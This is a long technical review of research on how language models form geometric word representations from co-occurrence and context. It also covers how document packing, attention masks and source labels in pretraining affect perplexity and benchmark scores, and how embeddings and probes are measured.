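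Removing direct pairs lowered accuracy on analogies between names and occupations from 45.1% to 12.0%, but adding replacement sentences brought it back to 34.9%. About 70% of the loss therefore came from having less text about the words, not from losing the pairs themselves. Accuracy on opposites rose, but that edit removed 42 million sentences, about 40% of the text, so many other counts changed as well.

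Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on a Wikipedia PMI table, setting the entries for each relation's pairs to zero, and found little loss. In their model of independent attributes, each word has exactly one partner that differs only in gender. Removing all such pairs changes one entry in each row, while the gender direction depends on every entry in the row. As with the months, the deletion is too small to rotate the leading eigenvectors.

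Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested Allen and Hospedales's explanation of analogies, which requires certain combinations of words to be paraphrases of each other. They found that the required relations don't hold in real data, and they describe the directions shared by analogous word pairs as weak.

The analogy test also has a known flaw. Chiang and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Linzen in which simply searching for the nearest word did about as well on some of the same questions. Part of the surviving accuracy may therefore show only that related words are still close together, not that the differences between them are still parallel.

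### From single links to a whole graph

word2vec can only learn from pairs, so these experiments show which pairs matter, and couldn't have shown that pairs don't. A transformer has other options. Even when its training data consists of nothing but pairs, it could give every token a random embedding and store the pairs in its later weights, as a lookup table:

$$f(u,v)=\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v)$$

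Here Φ(u) is the embedding of token u, and the matrix W makes the score f high only for pairs that occur in training. The embeddings would then contain no information about which tokens belong together. If the model instead scores pairs by the dot product Φ(u)·Φ(v), as word2vec does, training must arrange the embeddings themselves to fit the data.

In a chain of four tokens, A–B–C–D, where only neighbours occur together, the co-occurrence table has a 1 for each neighbouring pair and a 0 everywhere else. If the vectors keep only the two positive eigenvalues, A's dot product is 0.50 with B, 0.22 with C and 0 with D. A never occurs with C or D, but its vector is more similar to C's than to D's, because the compression makes similarity depend on distance along the chain.

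In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on graphs of this kind. Each training example contained a node and one of its neighbours, which the model had to predict. In small graphs, the learned embeddings reflected the layout of the whole graph, including relations between nodes that never appeared together.

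The researchers' main test used a graph with a root and many arms of equal length. A GPT-style transformer learned all the links in both directions, along with the full path from the root to some of the endpoints. They then asked it for the paths to the other endpoints. The first step away from the root is hard because the model must identify which arm leads to the given endpoint. If it had stored the links as a lookup table, it would have to follow them one by one, without any training on the intermediate steps of such a search. The model succeeded even on very large graphs. In an earlier version of the task, which put the links in the prompt instead of the training data, transformers failed even on small graphs.

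A transformer can build and use a global arrangement learned from pairs alone, but it is less clear why it does so. In word2vec theory, the geometry arises because short vectors force the model to compress what it learns. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the geometry appears even when the vectors are long enough for a lookup table and the training data has no path-finding examples. In a simplified two-layer model, they trace it to a bias toward leading eigenvectors that arises in ordinary training. They don't have a similar explanation for transformers, whose embeddings were also less geometric than the simplified model's. These experiments don't show how much pairs matter in ordinary text, because a graph's links contain little else to learn.

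### Predictable text with uninformative pairs

One can also generate text in which the pairs contain no information. Suppose a program flips two coins, writes the results as 0 or 1, and then writes a third digit, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. It then repeats this with new flips. The third digit is independent of each of the first two, although together they determine it. Any two digits in the text therefore match exactly half the time, whatever the distance between them. Every entry of M* is zero, so a word2vec-like model would have nothing to learn, even though every third digit can be predicted with certainty from the two before it.

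In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on this process and others. Their measure relies on belief states. The program is always in some hidden state, such as "about to write the third digit, which will be 1". A reader who knows the program but sees only its output can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities, which the reader updates with every new digit, is the belief state.

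The researchers calculated the belief state after each stretch of text and fitted a linear function to predict it from the transformer's activations. For a process with three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The points predicted from the activations formed the same fractal. For the coin-flip process, the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to recover the beliefs. The activations also distinguished beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens.

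This shows that pair counts aren't the only source of geometry in a transformer, at least for hidden states. The experiment doesn't show how much geometry comes from other sources in natural language, where pairs are very informative and nobody knows the generating process. The fractal also represents contexts, while the circle of months represents words.

A follow-up from 2026, *Transformers Learn Factored Representations*, looks at data with several independent parts. Three processes with three hidden states each have 27 combined states. A belief about the combined state takes 26 numbers, while separate beliefs about the three processes take 6 in total. The trained transformers represented the beliefs separately, with a different set of directions for each process. This resembles the combined theory of word vectors, in which season and gender occupy separate directions because they affect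 co-occurrence independently.

### Rearranging words within a prompt

A prompt can also change which words occur together, without any further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025; a different team from the one behind the right-angle proof) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They then generated a long list of words by a random walk between neighbours on the grid, and used the list as the prompt.

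For each word, the researchers averaged the hidden states from its appearances among the last 50 tokens. They measured how well these averages matched the grid with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 if not, and h_i is the average for word i. As the prompt grew, the energy fell and the first two principal components came to look like the grid. Soon after the energy reached its lowest point, the model's predictions of valid neighbours improved rapidly. On a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides in layer 26, where the prompt had put them.

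The days of the week were harder to rearrange. The researchers put them on a ring in a scrambled order, but the first two components still showed the days in their usual order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict the scrambled order well, so the strongest directions in the hidden states did not reliably show what its predictions depended on.

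Since the model's weights never changed, the new arrangement can't come from pair counts in the training text, but it could come from pair counts in the prompt. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model calculates something like a co-occurrence table as it processes the prompt. Their theory for a grid with open edges also reproduces the distortion near the edges, which Park and colleagues attribute to the random walk visiting the central words more often.

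A simpler mechanism may contribute, in which an attention head adds part of the previous word's vector to the current one. The previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so averaged over many visits, each word's hidden state contains a mixture of its neighbours. This pulls neighbours together even if the model has learned nothing about the grid as a whole. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues changed the hidden states along the leading components, which affected the predictions, so the arrangement is probably more than a by-product.

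*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeats the task and reports that models often can't use the new arrangement flexibly. For some combinations of model and graph, the arrangement formed early and then deteriorated as the prompt grew longer.

### One word, two tokens

The studies above compare vectors before and after a change. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks learning over time. It uses transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes on the scene, such as "takes book from mother". The tokenizer gives each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model has to learn from the data that "book" in a note and "book" in speech belong together.

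The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers with 4, 12 and 18 layers, using five random starts. They tested 100 nouns by giving the model a note such as "asked for a new book", followed by the spoken words "I love this". They compared the probability of the spoken "book" with its probability when the note mentioned something else, such as a toy. The average difference in log-probability, called the grounding gain, rose throughout training.

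To see whether co-occurrence explained the gain, Wu and colleagues counted how many 512-token training sequences contained both forms of each noun. Early in training, nouns with higher counts had larger gains, and the fit between count and gain improved quickly. Later the fit declined while the gain continued to rise. They conclude that the models first use surface co-occurrence and then learn something richer.

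The decline alone doesn't prove this. A model that learned only from pair counts would learn frequent pairs first, so its early progress would follow the counts. Once it had also learned the rarer pairs, its fit to the counts would weaken, even though it had learned nothing else. In word2vec theory, too, the final dot product depends on how much more often a pair occurs than expected by chance, not on its raw count.

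The attention heads provide better evidence. In the 12-layer model, some heads carry information from the noun in the note to the position where the model predicts the spoken noun. Static word vectors have no equivalent mechanism. When the researchers switched off these heads (about seven on average) after 20,000 training steps, the surprisal of the correct noun, or its negative log probability, rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. The researchers measured predictions and attention, so the study doesn't show whether the geometry of the vectors also moves away from co-occurrence.

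### Main cause or first stage

Karkada and colleagues favour co-occurrence as the main cause of the geometry. They point out that the same shapes appear in word vectors and in large models with very different designs. The graph experiments support this view, since transformers built a global arrangement without being forced to. Alternatively, pair counts may shape an early stage, which learning to predict from context then builds on or replaces. The coin-flip process, the rearranged prompts and the attention heads all show transformers using information that no table of word pairs from the training text contains.

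The two views mostly concern different vectors, so they conflict less than they seem to. Pair counts could largely determine the embeddings while context determines much of the hidden states. The views conflict mainly over shapes such as the ring of months in Gemma's hidden states, which either pair counts or context could produce.

Deleting the month pairs from a large model's training text wouldn't show which view is right, because seasonal words would probably restore the ring on either view, just as they do for word vectors. A useful experiment would have to break the link between the calendar and thousands of other words, for example by swapping month names at random throughout the text, and train a transformer on the altered text. None of these studies did this. They edited tables, retrained word2vec or used small transformers and artificial data, and the one experiment on an 8-billion-parameter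 model changed only its prompt.

One observation from Gemma 2 2B suggests how the two sources might combine. When the prompt is only a month's name, "May" sits away from the circle in every layer, presumably because it is also a common verb. When the prompt begins "The month of the year is", "May" moves layer by layer into its place between April and June.

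## Experiments on packing, masking and source labels

If developers pack documents together without a document mask, the model has to learn from the marker between them that the earlier text is irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues tested how well this works by training 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 150 billion tokens, changing only how documents shared a sequence. They knew of no earlier systematic analysis.

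Three of their four strategies used a plain causal mask, with an EOS token after each document. In random packing, a Wikipedia article could follow a code file. In same-source packing, code followed code and encyclopedia articles followed encyclopedia articles. In similar-document packing, a keyword search picked each next document from a pool of 3,072, choosing the one most similar to the document before it. The fourth used a document mask. The researchers tried each strategy with sequences of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

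### Perplexity with and without the mask

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the N correct tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A lower perplexity means that a model predicts a text better. If a model gives the two correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time.

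| Average perplexity | Random | Same source | Similar documents | Document mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 9.17 | 8.83 | 8.55 | 8.41 |
| 8,192 tokens | 9.07 | 8.85 | 8.29 | 8.08 |

With the shorter sequences, the mask raised the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 10.9% to 11.9%. Packing similar documents together achieved about four-fifths of that improvement without a mask.

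How much the mask slows the model depends on the software. The 4% slowdown occurred with attention code that handles separate documents directly. Two implementations that use a full matrix of allowed token pairs were 32% and 52% slower than the plain causal mask.

The average hides large differences between the seven sources. Dividing the number of tokens from each source by its number of documents gives the average lengths in this table, which is for sequences of 8,192 tokens:

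| Source | Tokens per document | Random packing | Document mask | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (GitHub) | 1,500 | 7.50 | 5.01 | 33% |
| Wikipedia | 800 | 7.01 | 6.07 | 13% |
| Web pages (C4) | 500 | 14.42 | 13.17 | 9% |
| Questions and answers (StackExchange) | 700 | 8.63 | 7.89 | 9% |
| Web pages (CommonCrawl) | 1,800 | 9.65 | 8.99 | 7% |
| Books | 130,000 | 11.34 | 10.70 | 6% |
| Scientific papers | 18,000 | 4.91 | 4.71 | 4% |

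Books and papers gained least, as expected if unrelated text is most harmful near the start of a document. Code files don't fit this pattern, since they are about as long as web pages but gained far more. Packing code only with other code hardly helped (7.01), but packing it with similar code did (5.46). A file from an unrelated project seems to be nearly as harmful as a news article.

### Scoring each document alone

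Zhao and colleagues computed perplexity on each test document separately, with no other text in front of it. This favours the document mask, which trains the model under the same condition. With random packing, only the first document in each sequence has nothing in front of it, which is roughly one document in eight at 8,192 tokens. Some of the gap in perplexity could therefore come from unfamiliar test conditions.

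The downstream tasks are a better check, because many of their prompts contain several separate pieces of text. The classification prompts contained 20 or 48 worked examples. The closed-book prompts contained 12 or 48 examples, followed by a question the model had to answer from memory. The reading tasks included passages that contained the answer or that a search engine had retrieved for the question. The table gives average scores in per cent.

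| Task and sequence length | Random | Same source | Similar documents | Document mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 2,048 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Classification, 8,192 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Closed-book questions, 2,048 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Closed-book questions, 8,192 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reading, 2,048 | 30.3 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 32.5 |
| Reading, 8,192 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 33.2 |

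(For similar documents in the last row, the paper prints 34.5, but its six task scores average 32.7.)

The mask beat random packing by 1.3 to 8.8 points in every row. Unfamiliar test conditions are unlikely to explain this, since a prompt with 48 worked examples looks more like a packed sequence than a single document. In another test, the researchers gave the models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. The models trained with the mask or with similar documents tended to do better when that passage was at the beginning or in the middle.

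These scores are noisy, so the smallest differences between them may be due to chance. On some classification tasks, changing the examples in the prompt made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of more than 10 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

Similar documents may also help because they repeat the same words. Earlier studies had linked such bursts of repetition to better learning from examples in a prompt, and Zhao and colleagues found more repetition in sequences of similar documents. But their masked training sequences were no more repetitive than those of same-source packing, and the masked models still did much better. Less distraction therefore seems to explain the mask's benefit better than repetition does.

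### A smaller effect on plain web text

In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the mask had a much smaller effect on perplexity. They trained models with 13 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The mask alone lowered perplexity from 9.64 to 9.53, or about 1%, compared with 8% for Zhao and colleagues at the same sequence length. Both teams scored each test document on its own, so the scoring can't explain the difference.

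Much of the difference may come from which documents were packed together. Zhao and colleagues' random packing mixed code, papers and prose, whereas Ding and colleagues' data always packed web pages with other web pages. The closest match in Zhao and colleagues' study is same-source packing of CommonCrawl pages in sequences of 2,048 tokens, where the mask lowered perplexity by only 1.5%, from 11.81 to 11.63.

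Model size and the amount of training may also affect how much the mask helps. In a side experiment with 300-million-parameter models trained on only 13 billion tokens, Zhao and colleagues found that the mask lowered perplexity by 20%, from 15.47 to 12.44. If models with more capacity and more training learn to ignore unrelated text, a mask would help them less. The small models had both fewer parameters and less training than the main ones, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Zhao and colleagues warn that larger models might give different results.

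*KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean-English model, describes a test similar in scale to the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The developers compared four masks by training 1.33-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens of English web text. All nine benchmark scores were higher with a document mask than with a causal mask, and the average rose from 43.38% to 44.48%.

The other two masks make the result harder to interpret. Limiting attention to the previous 1,024 tokens made no difference under the causal mask (43.33%), but it removed most of the gain from the document mask (43.59%). Most web documents are shorter than 1,024 tokens, so the limit should have had little effect under the document mask. Differences of about one point between such runs may be partly due to chance.

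### Cutting documents in two

Ding and colleagues focused mainly on the unmarked boundaries that appear when a program cuts a document to fit a sequence. If a Python file defines a variable in one sequence and uses it in the next, the model learns from the second sequence to use undefined names.

They illustrate the problem with a simplified text of zeros and ones, in which every token after the first copies the first with a fixed probability, for example 0.9. A model trained on whole sequences learns this rule. A model trained only on sequences missing their first token can learn only how often two later tokens agree, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Given a complete text, it assigns probability 0.82 instead of 0.9 to the second token matching the first. This makes its loss on that token 8% higher, and more training data of the same kind would not help.

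To avoid such cuts, the researchers packed whole documents into sequences, much as Reflection does in Beam's later training stage, but they split documents too long for a sequence instead of discarding them. This method increased the number of sequences by less than 0.003%. The next table compares results for the mask alone with results for the mask plus whole documents. Summarization results are ROUGE-2 scores, which measure overlap with a reference summary, and results for the other tasks are percentages.

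| | Perplexity | Reading | Inference | Following the context | Summaries | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut documents, no mask | 9.64 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 40.6 | 12.16 | 64.4 |
| Cut documents, mask | 9.53 | 47.9 | 50.4 | 42.4 | 11.79 | 64.8 |
| Whole documents, mask | 9.53 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 13.14 | 64.8 |

The mask alone improved results on four of the five groups of tasks but made summaries worse. Also keeping documents whole improved results on nearly all tasks, most of all those where the prompt contradicts what the model has memorized. Perplexity didn't change despite these further gains, so it is a poor guide to how packing affects a model.

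In a separate comparison on code, 7-billion-parameter models trained on whole documents with a mask wrote fewer programs with undefined names. On one set of problems, the share of such programs fell from 9.5% to 4.0%. The comparison changed the packing and the mask together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### A marker or a mask

In all these experiments, the models without a mask still had a marker between documents. *UltraLLaDA* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) also tested leaving the marker out. The researchers extended the context of LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, by training it for 600 steps on sequences of 64,000 tokens from a collection of books. One version had nothing between the texts, a second had an end-of-document token between them, and a third used a document mask. They tested all three versions on two sets of long-text tasks, LongBench (cut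 off at 16,000 tokens) and RULER (at four lengths).

| Average score | LongBench | RULER 4K | RULER 8K | RULER 16K | RULER 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between texts | 38.2 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
| Marker | 39.1 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 83.0 | 70.8 |
| Document mask | 39.3 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 77.5 | 73.6 |

The choice made little difference at short lengths. At 16,000 tokens, the marker alone raised the score by 8.5 points and did better than the mask, but at 32,000 tokens the mask scored higher. Its lead came from finding a single sentence in a long text, where it scored 93% against the marker's 86%. At answering questions, it scored 29% against the marker's 36%.

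He and colleagues conclude that a marker is enough at moderate lengths but that very long sequences need a mask. This is plausible and agrees with Meta's experience with Llama 3, but it rests on one training run per method. LLaDA also attends in both directions, so without a mask each text is exposed to unrelated texts both before and after it. A boundary signal may well help less in a model like GPT-2, which attends only to earlier text.

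### When the neighbours are related

A document mask also blocks useful text from other documents. Zhao and colleagues' experiments show this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, random packing scored 10.5%, the document mask 12.6% and similar-document packing 14.5%. The order was the same with the shorter sequences. Packing similar documents together trains a model to use one document to predict another, which a document mask prevents.

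Some developers now allow attention between documents for this reason. Trillion Labs' *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which only about a tenth were in languages other than English, mostly Korean. The company put documents from at least two languages into each sequence and let tokens attend across the language boundary, hoping that the model would apply what it had learned in English to the other languages. The finished model did well on Korean benchmarks, but the report's ablations cover the training data and the vocabulary, not the attention pattern, so we can't tell how much this design contributed.

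*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from a setting where text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. The researchers trained 300-million-parameter models repeatedly on only 200 million tokens of web text, and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each page up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article. Adding the rewrites in random order improved predictions of real web text as much as having 1.48 times as much real text would have.

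The researchers then placed all the rewrites of a page one after another, followed by the original page, which raised the figure to 1.64. Both versions had EOS tokens between documents and no document mask. They differed in the order of the documents and in training settings, such as the number of repetitions, which the researchers tuned separately for each version. Part of the gain came from those settings, because the ordered version could train for longer before it overfitted. The ordered version still did better when trained with the random version's settings, but its lead no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

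Test pages of at most 621 tokens showed the same trend, so the benefit wasn't limited to long texts. Putting the original page last worked slightly better than putting it first. Kim and colleagues suspect that the model learns more by reconstructing a detailed page from a vaguer rewrite than by doing the reverse.

They also compared results with and without the document mask. The mask helped with real web pages alone, as it had for Zhao and colleagues. With rewrites in random order, its effect was within the noise. In earlier trials on natural text with more closely related documents, such as a collection of news articles, removing the mask helped a lot, but only when the models trained on the same text repeatedly. The paper gives no figures for those trials.

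These results suggest that the harm comes from unrelated text rather than from crossing a boundary in itself, since open attention hurts with random neighbours but can help with related ones. However, if relatedness were all that mattered, similar-document packing should have matched the mask on perplexity, and in the study by Zhao and colleagues it fell slightly short. The keyword search may have found too few good matches, or the test on single documents may have favoured the mask. The clearest gains from open attention also come from small models that saw their data many times, and developers don't usually train large models that way.

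### What a lower loss leaves open

These scores do not measure what a model represents. The document mask gave the lowest perplexity, but it prevents the model from detecting document boundaries. A model with a causal mask can represent the boundaries very well and still score worse, because it must use part of its capacity to ignore earlier documents.

Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly. After training, they joined two random documents and replaced the EOS token between them with a line break. Perplexity rose by 14% to 15% in the models trained with a causal mask, but changed by less than 1% in the masked model, which was never trained on text that followed an EOS token. The causal models had therefore learned to use the marker, and some information about it must reach the hidden states of the second document. The test doesn't show what form that information takes or which layers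 contain it.

The researchers also measured attention to the unrelated document, which was 256 tokens long. At the 256th token of the second document, the unrelated document still received 45% to 52% of the attention, averaged over layers. Evenly spread attention would have given it about half.

Attention weights are hard to interpret here, so this result doesn't establish that the boundary had little effect on the models. The first token of a sequence often acts as an attention sink, receiving much of the weight regardless of its content, and in this test it belonged to the unrelated document. The weights also don't account for the size of the value vectors, so an intervention on the hidden states would be more informative.

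The researchers also did not measure the geometry of the word vectors. They compared predictions and attention, but packing similar documents could change the embeddings too.

### Labels for the source

An EOS token marks where a document stops, but it doesn't identify the document. Researchers have tried several ways of adding that information.

Google's BERT, which Devlin and colleagues introduced in 2018, took two passages at a time and added a learned segment vector to each token's embedding, one vector for the first passage and another for the second. BERT was trained to predict whether the second passage followed the first in the original text. It did in half of the training examples, and in the other half the second passage was chosen at random from the training text. The segment vectors marked which tokens belonged to the same passage, but they didn't identify its source, because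 any passage could come first or second.

A year later, the developers of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, dropped the task of judging whether the passages belonged together, and performance stayed the same or improved slightly. According to Ding and colleagues, the RoBERTa study also found very little harm from combining sentences from several documents in one sequence. These results don't isolate the effect of the segment vectors. They also may not apply to GPT-style models, because BERT-style models fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text and usually train on short passages.

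Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put a web address such as "en.wikipedia.org" in front of each training document. They left the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way used 33% less data to match the downstream performance of ordinary training. Addresses in the prompt also influenced what the finished models wrote. For instance, adding "wikipedia.org" made harmful text less likely.

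Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked about as well, so the benefit can't depend on the meaning of the words in an address. The label probably helps by grouping documents from the same site, even when they are millions of sequences apart. A document mask can't do this because it only separates documents packed into the same sequence.

A source label in front of a document helps the model predict the text, but it doesn't train the model to name the source of a fact. Because of the causal mask, the model can learn to predict the label from the text only if the label also comes after the facts.

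In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) gave every document a unique identifier and trained a model to associate it with the document's content. They then fine-tuned the model to cite the identifier when asked for the source of an answer. On synthetic data, the model learned to name the right document with little increase in perplexity. This depended on data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the documents as well as the originals. One likely reason is that a model that sees a document in only one form can tie the identifier to the exact wording instead of to each fact.

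The method has not yet been shown to work on ordinary web text, where many documents state the same fact and no single one is its source. Standard training does not include document identifiers or practice in citing them, so a model that has learned where documents end may still be unable to identify which document it learned a given fact from.

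## Measurements of word meaning in trained models

The remaining kind of evidence comes from measuring the vectors inside trained models that developers have released. The embedding matrix is the easiest place to start.

### A crowded embedding table

In many trained models, most of the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, as if they lay inside a narrow cone. Even unrelated words therefore often have embeddings separated by much less than a right angle. Two randomly chosen directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be nearly at right angles.

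Researchers usually measure how similar two word vectors are with the cosine, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If two vectors of length 1 are at right angles, and we add to both a vector of length 2 that is at right angles to each, the new vectors have a dot product of 4 and lengths of √5. Their cosine is therefore 0.8, although they share only the part we added. A shared part like this can make unrelated words seem alike when they are compared by raw cosine, but it doesn't affect principal components.

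In 2019, Gao, He and colleagues traced the cone to rare tokens. When a model predicts the next token from a hidden state h, a training step changes the unembedding vector of token z by

$$\Delta u_z=\eta\,(y_z-p_z)\,h$$

where η is the step size, p_z is the probability that the model gave to z, and y_z is 1 if z really comes next and 0 if not. Training regularly pulls a common token's vector towards the hidden states that precede it. For a rare token, y_z is almost always 0, so nearly every step pushes its vector away from the current hidden state, whatever the text is about. Rare tokens therefore drift in much the same direction. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so two of its tokens can have similar embeddings just because both are rare.

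The extreme case is a token that almost never occurs in the training data. Developers may build the tokenizer on one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string that is frequent in the first can be missing from the second. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins found that GPT-3 models couldn't repeat it when asked. Land and Bartolo showed in 2024 that one can find candidates for such tokens from the weights alone, for instance by looking for unusually short embeddings, and then confirm them by asking the model to repeat them. GlitchMiner, a later method, searches for tokens that make the model's prediction most uncertain. The vectors of these tokens contain almost no information about the words they occur with, so anyone who studies a whole embedding table has to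 decide how to handle them.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested in 2025 whether the embedding table as a whole forms a smooth shape. Many methods assume the manifold hypothesis, which says that high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold, a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. If points are scattered evenly on a manifold with d dimensions, the number within a small distance r of any point grows like r^d. Doubling the distance takes in about four times as many points on a surface and eight times as many in a solid. The researchers counted each token's neighbours at increasing distances and checked whether the count grew as regularly as a smooth shape requires, allowing for some shapes more general than manifolds. In several open models, many tokens failed the test.

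This is evidence against assuming that a small step in embedding space is a small change in meaning everywhere. It is compatible with the circle of months, because twelve tokens can lie close to a circle however the other 50,000 are arranged. Robinson and colleagues also argue that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable responses than equivalent prompts without them.

### From word pieces to words

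The embedding table has no vector for a word that the tokenizer splits. If "lower" reaches the model as "low" and "er", neither embedding represents the whole word. Because of the causal mask, the model can first combine the two in the hidden state at "er".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues found in 2024 that models combine a word's pieces at the last piece, mostly in the early and middle layers. They took the hidden state at that position and fed it back into the model in place of an ordinary embedding. The model treated this vector as the whole word, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. This also happened when the researchers split common words into arbitrary pieces or added typos. They describe this as an inner vocabulary that is larger than the tokenizer's.

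The same study also found that a classifier can tell real words from invented ones. This is weaker evidence than feeding the vector back, since a classifier could succeed just because the pieces of real words follow each other more often than those of invented words.

### One spelling, several meanings

After combining the pieces of a word, the model still has to distinguish between the word's possible senses. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, suggest testing this with words like "current", which means different things in physics, economics and geography. Apart from position, every occurrence has the same vector at the embedding layer. If the vectors separate by subject in a later layer, the difference must come from the context.

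To measure the separation, they use the silhouette coefficient. For one occurrence of "current" it is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is the average distance to other occurrences from the same subject and b the average distance to those from the other subject. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. The manual recommends comparing only two subjects at a time. With three, b refers only to the nearest other group, so two subjects that lie close together lower each other's scores and make the third look unusually distinct.

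The manual describes a method and contains no results, but it summarizes a 2026 study by Scott and colleagues. The study found that in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B, the two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers. They came closer together by the final layers, even though the model's predictions continued to diverge. An earlier study of Llama 2's 32 layers found that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8. Someone who checked only the last layer could conclude that a model hardly distinguishes the senses.

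The example of "May" shows how context can select one sense of a word. When Karkada and colleagues put "The month of the year is" before "May", its vector in Gemma 2 2B moved into the circle of months, which it never did without those words. The context has to come before "May" because the causal mask keeps later words from affecting its vector. Word-vector theory can't describe this movement because it gives each word one position. The researchers converted their Wikipedia text to lower case, so the month and the verb share a single vector there.

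Karkada and colleagues made the comparison with plots and didn't measure the distance from the circle. They also didn't intervene on the state, so we don't know whether predictions about May improve as May's vector moves. But the two prompts end in the same word and go through the same weights, so the context must cause the difference between their vectors.

### When the probe does the work

Gurnee and Tegmark produced their maps and timelines with linear probes on the Llama 2 models. The probes became more accurate through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and more flexible probes did little better. This is evidence that information about places and dates is easy to extract from the hidden states, but not that the model contains a map in the usual sense, since static word vectors pass the same controls.

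A probe also learns from its own training examples, and in 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much. The researcher gives every word a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 2 and "run" always a 5, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The vectors can't contain the random labels, so any success comes from the probe memorizing each word's label. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one, most of its success on the real task may come from memorization.

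Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, trained classifiers to predict how strongly a reader emphasizes each word in audiobook recordings, on a three-point scale. In a related control, they replaced the model's vectors with random ones, one fixed vector per word.

| Input | Classifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | Its most frequent label | 62.0% |
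| Embedding layer of Qwen3.8 27B | Linear probe | 62.9% |
| Hidden states of Qwen3.8 27B | Linear probe | 66.7% |
| Random word vectors | Recurrent network | 66.6% |
| Best hidden states of any text model | Recurrent network | 68.0% |

The recurrent network processes the whole sentence in both directions, so it can learn from the labels how neighbouring words affect emphasis. It reached 66.6% without a language model. Without that comparison, a reader might attribute the 68.0% to information in the hidden states, although the classifier had learned most of it from the labels.

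The linear probe works on one vector at a time, so it can't combine words. Its gain of 3.8 points over the embedding layer must therefore come from context that the model had already put into the hidden state. The experiment supports this claim, which is much narrower than "the model predicts emphasis with 67% accuracy".

Qwen3.8 27B did worse when the researchers asked it for the labels directly. It got 58.6% correct without examples and 62.0% with 500 examples in the prompt. Adjusting for a general preference for certain labels didn't eliminate the difference. Other prompts might, but with the ones they tried, the model's hidden states contained information about emphasis that its answers didn't reflect.

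### How often a fact appears in training

A probe extracts a property from one vector. One can also ask whether a relation between two things, such as a country and its capital, corresponds to a single linear map. If s is the hidden state for the country, the test is whether the same matrix W and vector b work for every country:

$$o\approx Ws+b$$

where o is the state from which the model predicts the capital. To estimate W, researchers take a few examples, calculate how a small change in s changes o in each of them, and average the results. They then try the map on other countries. Some relations pass this test and others don't, even when the model answers questions about both correctly.

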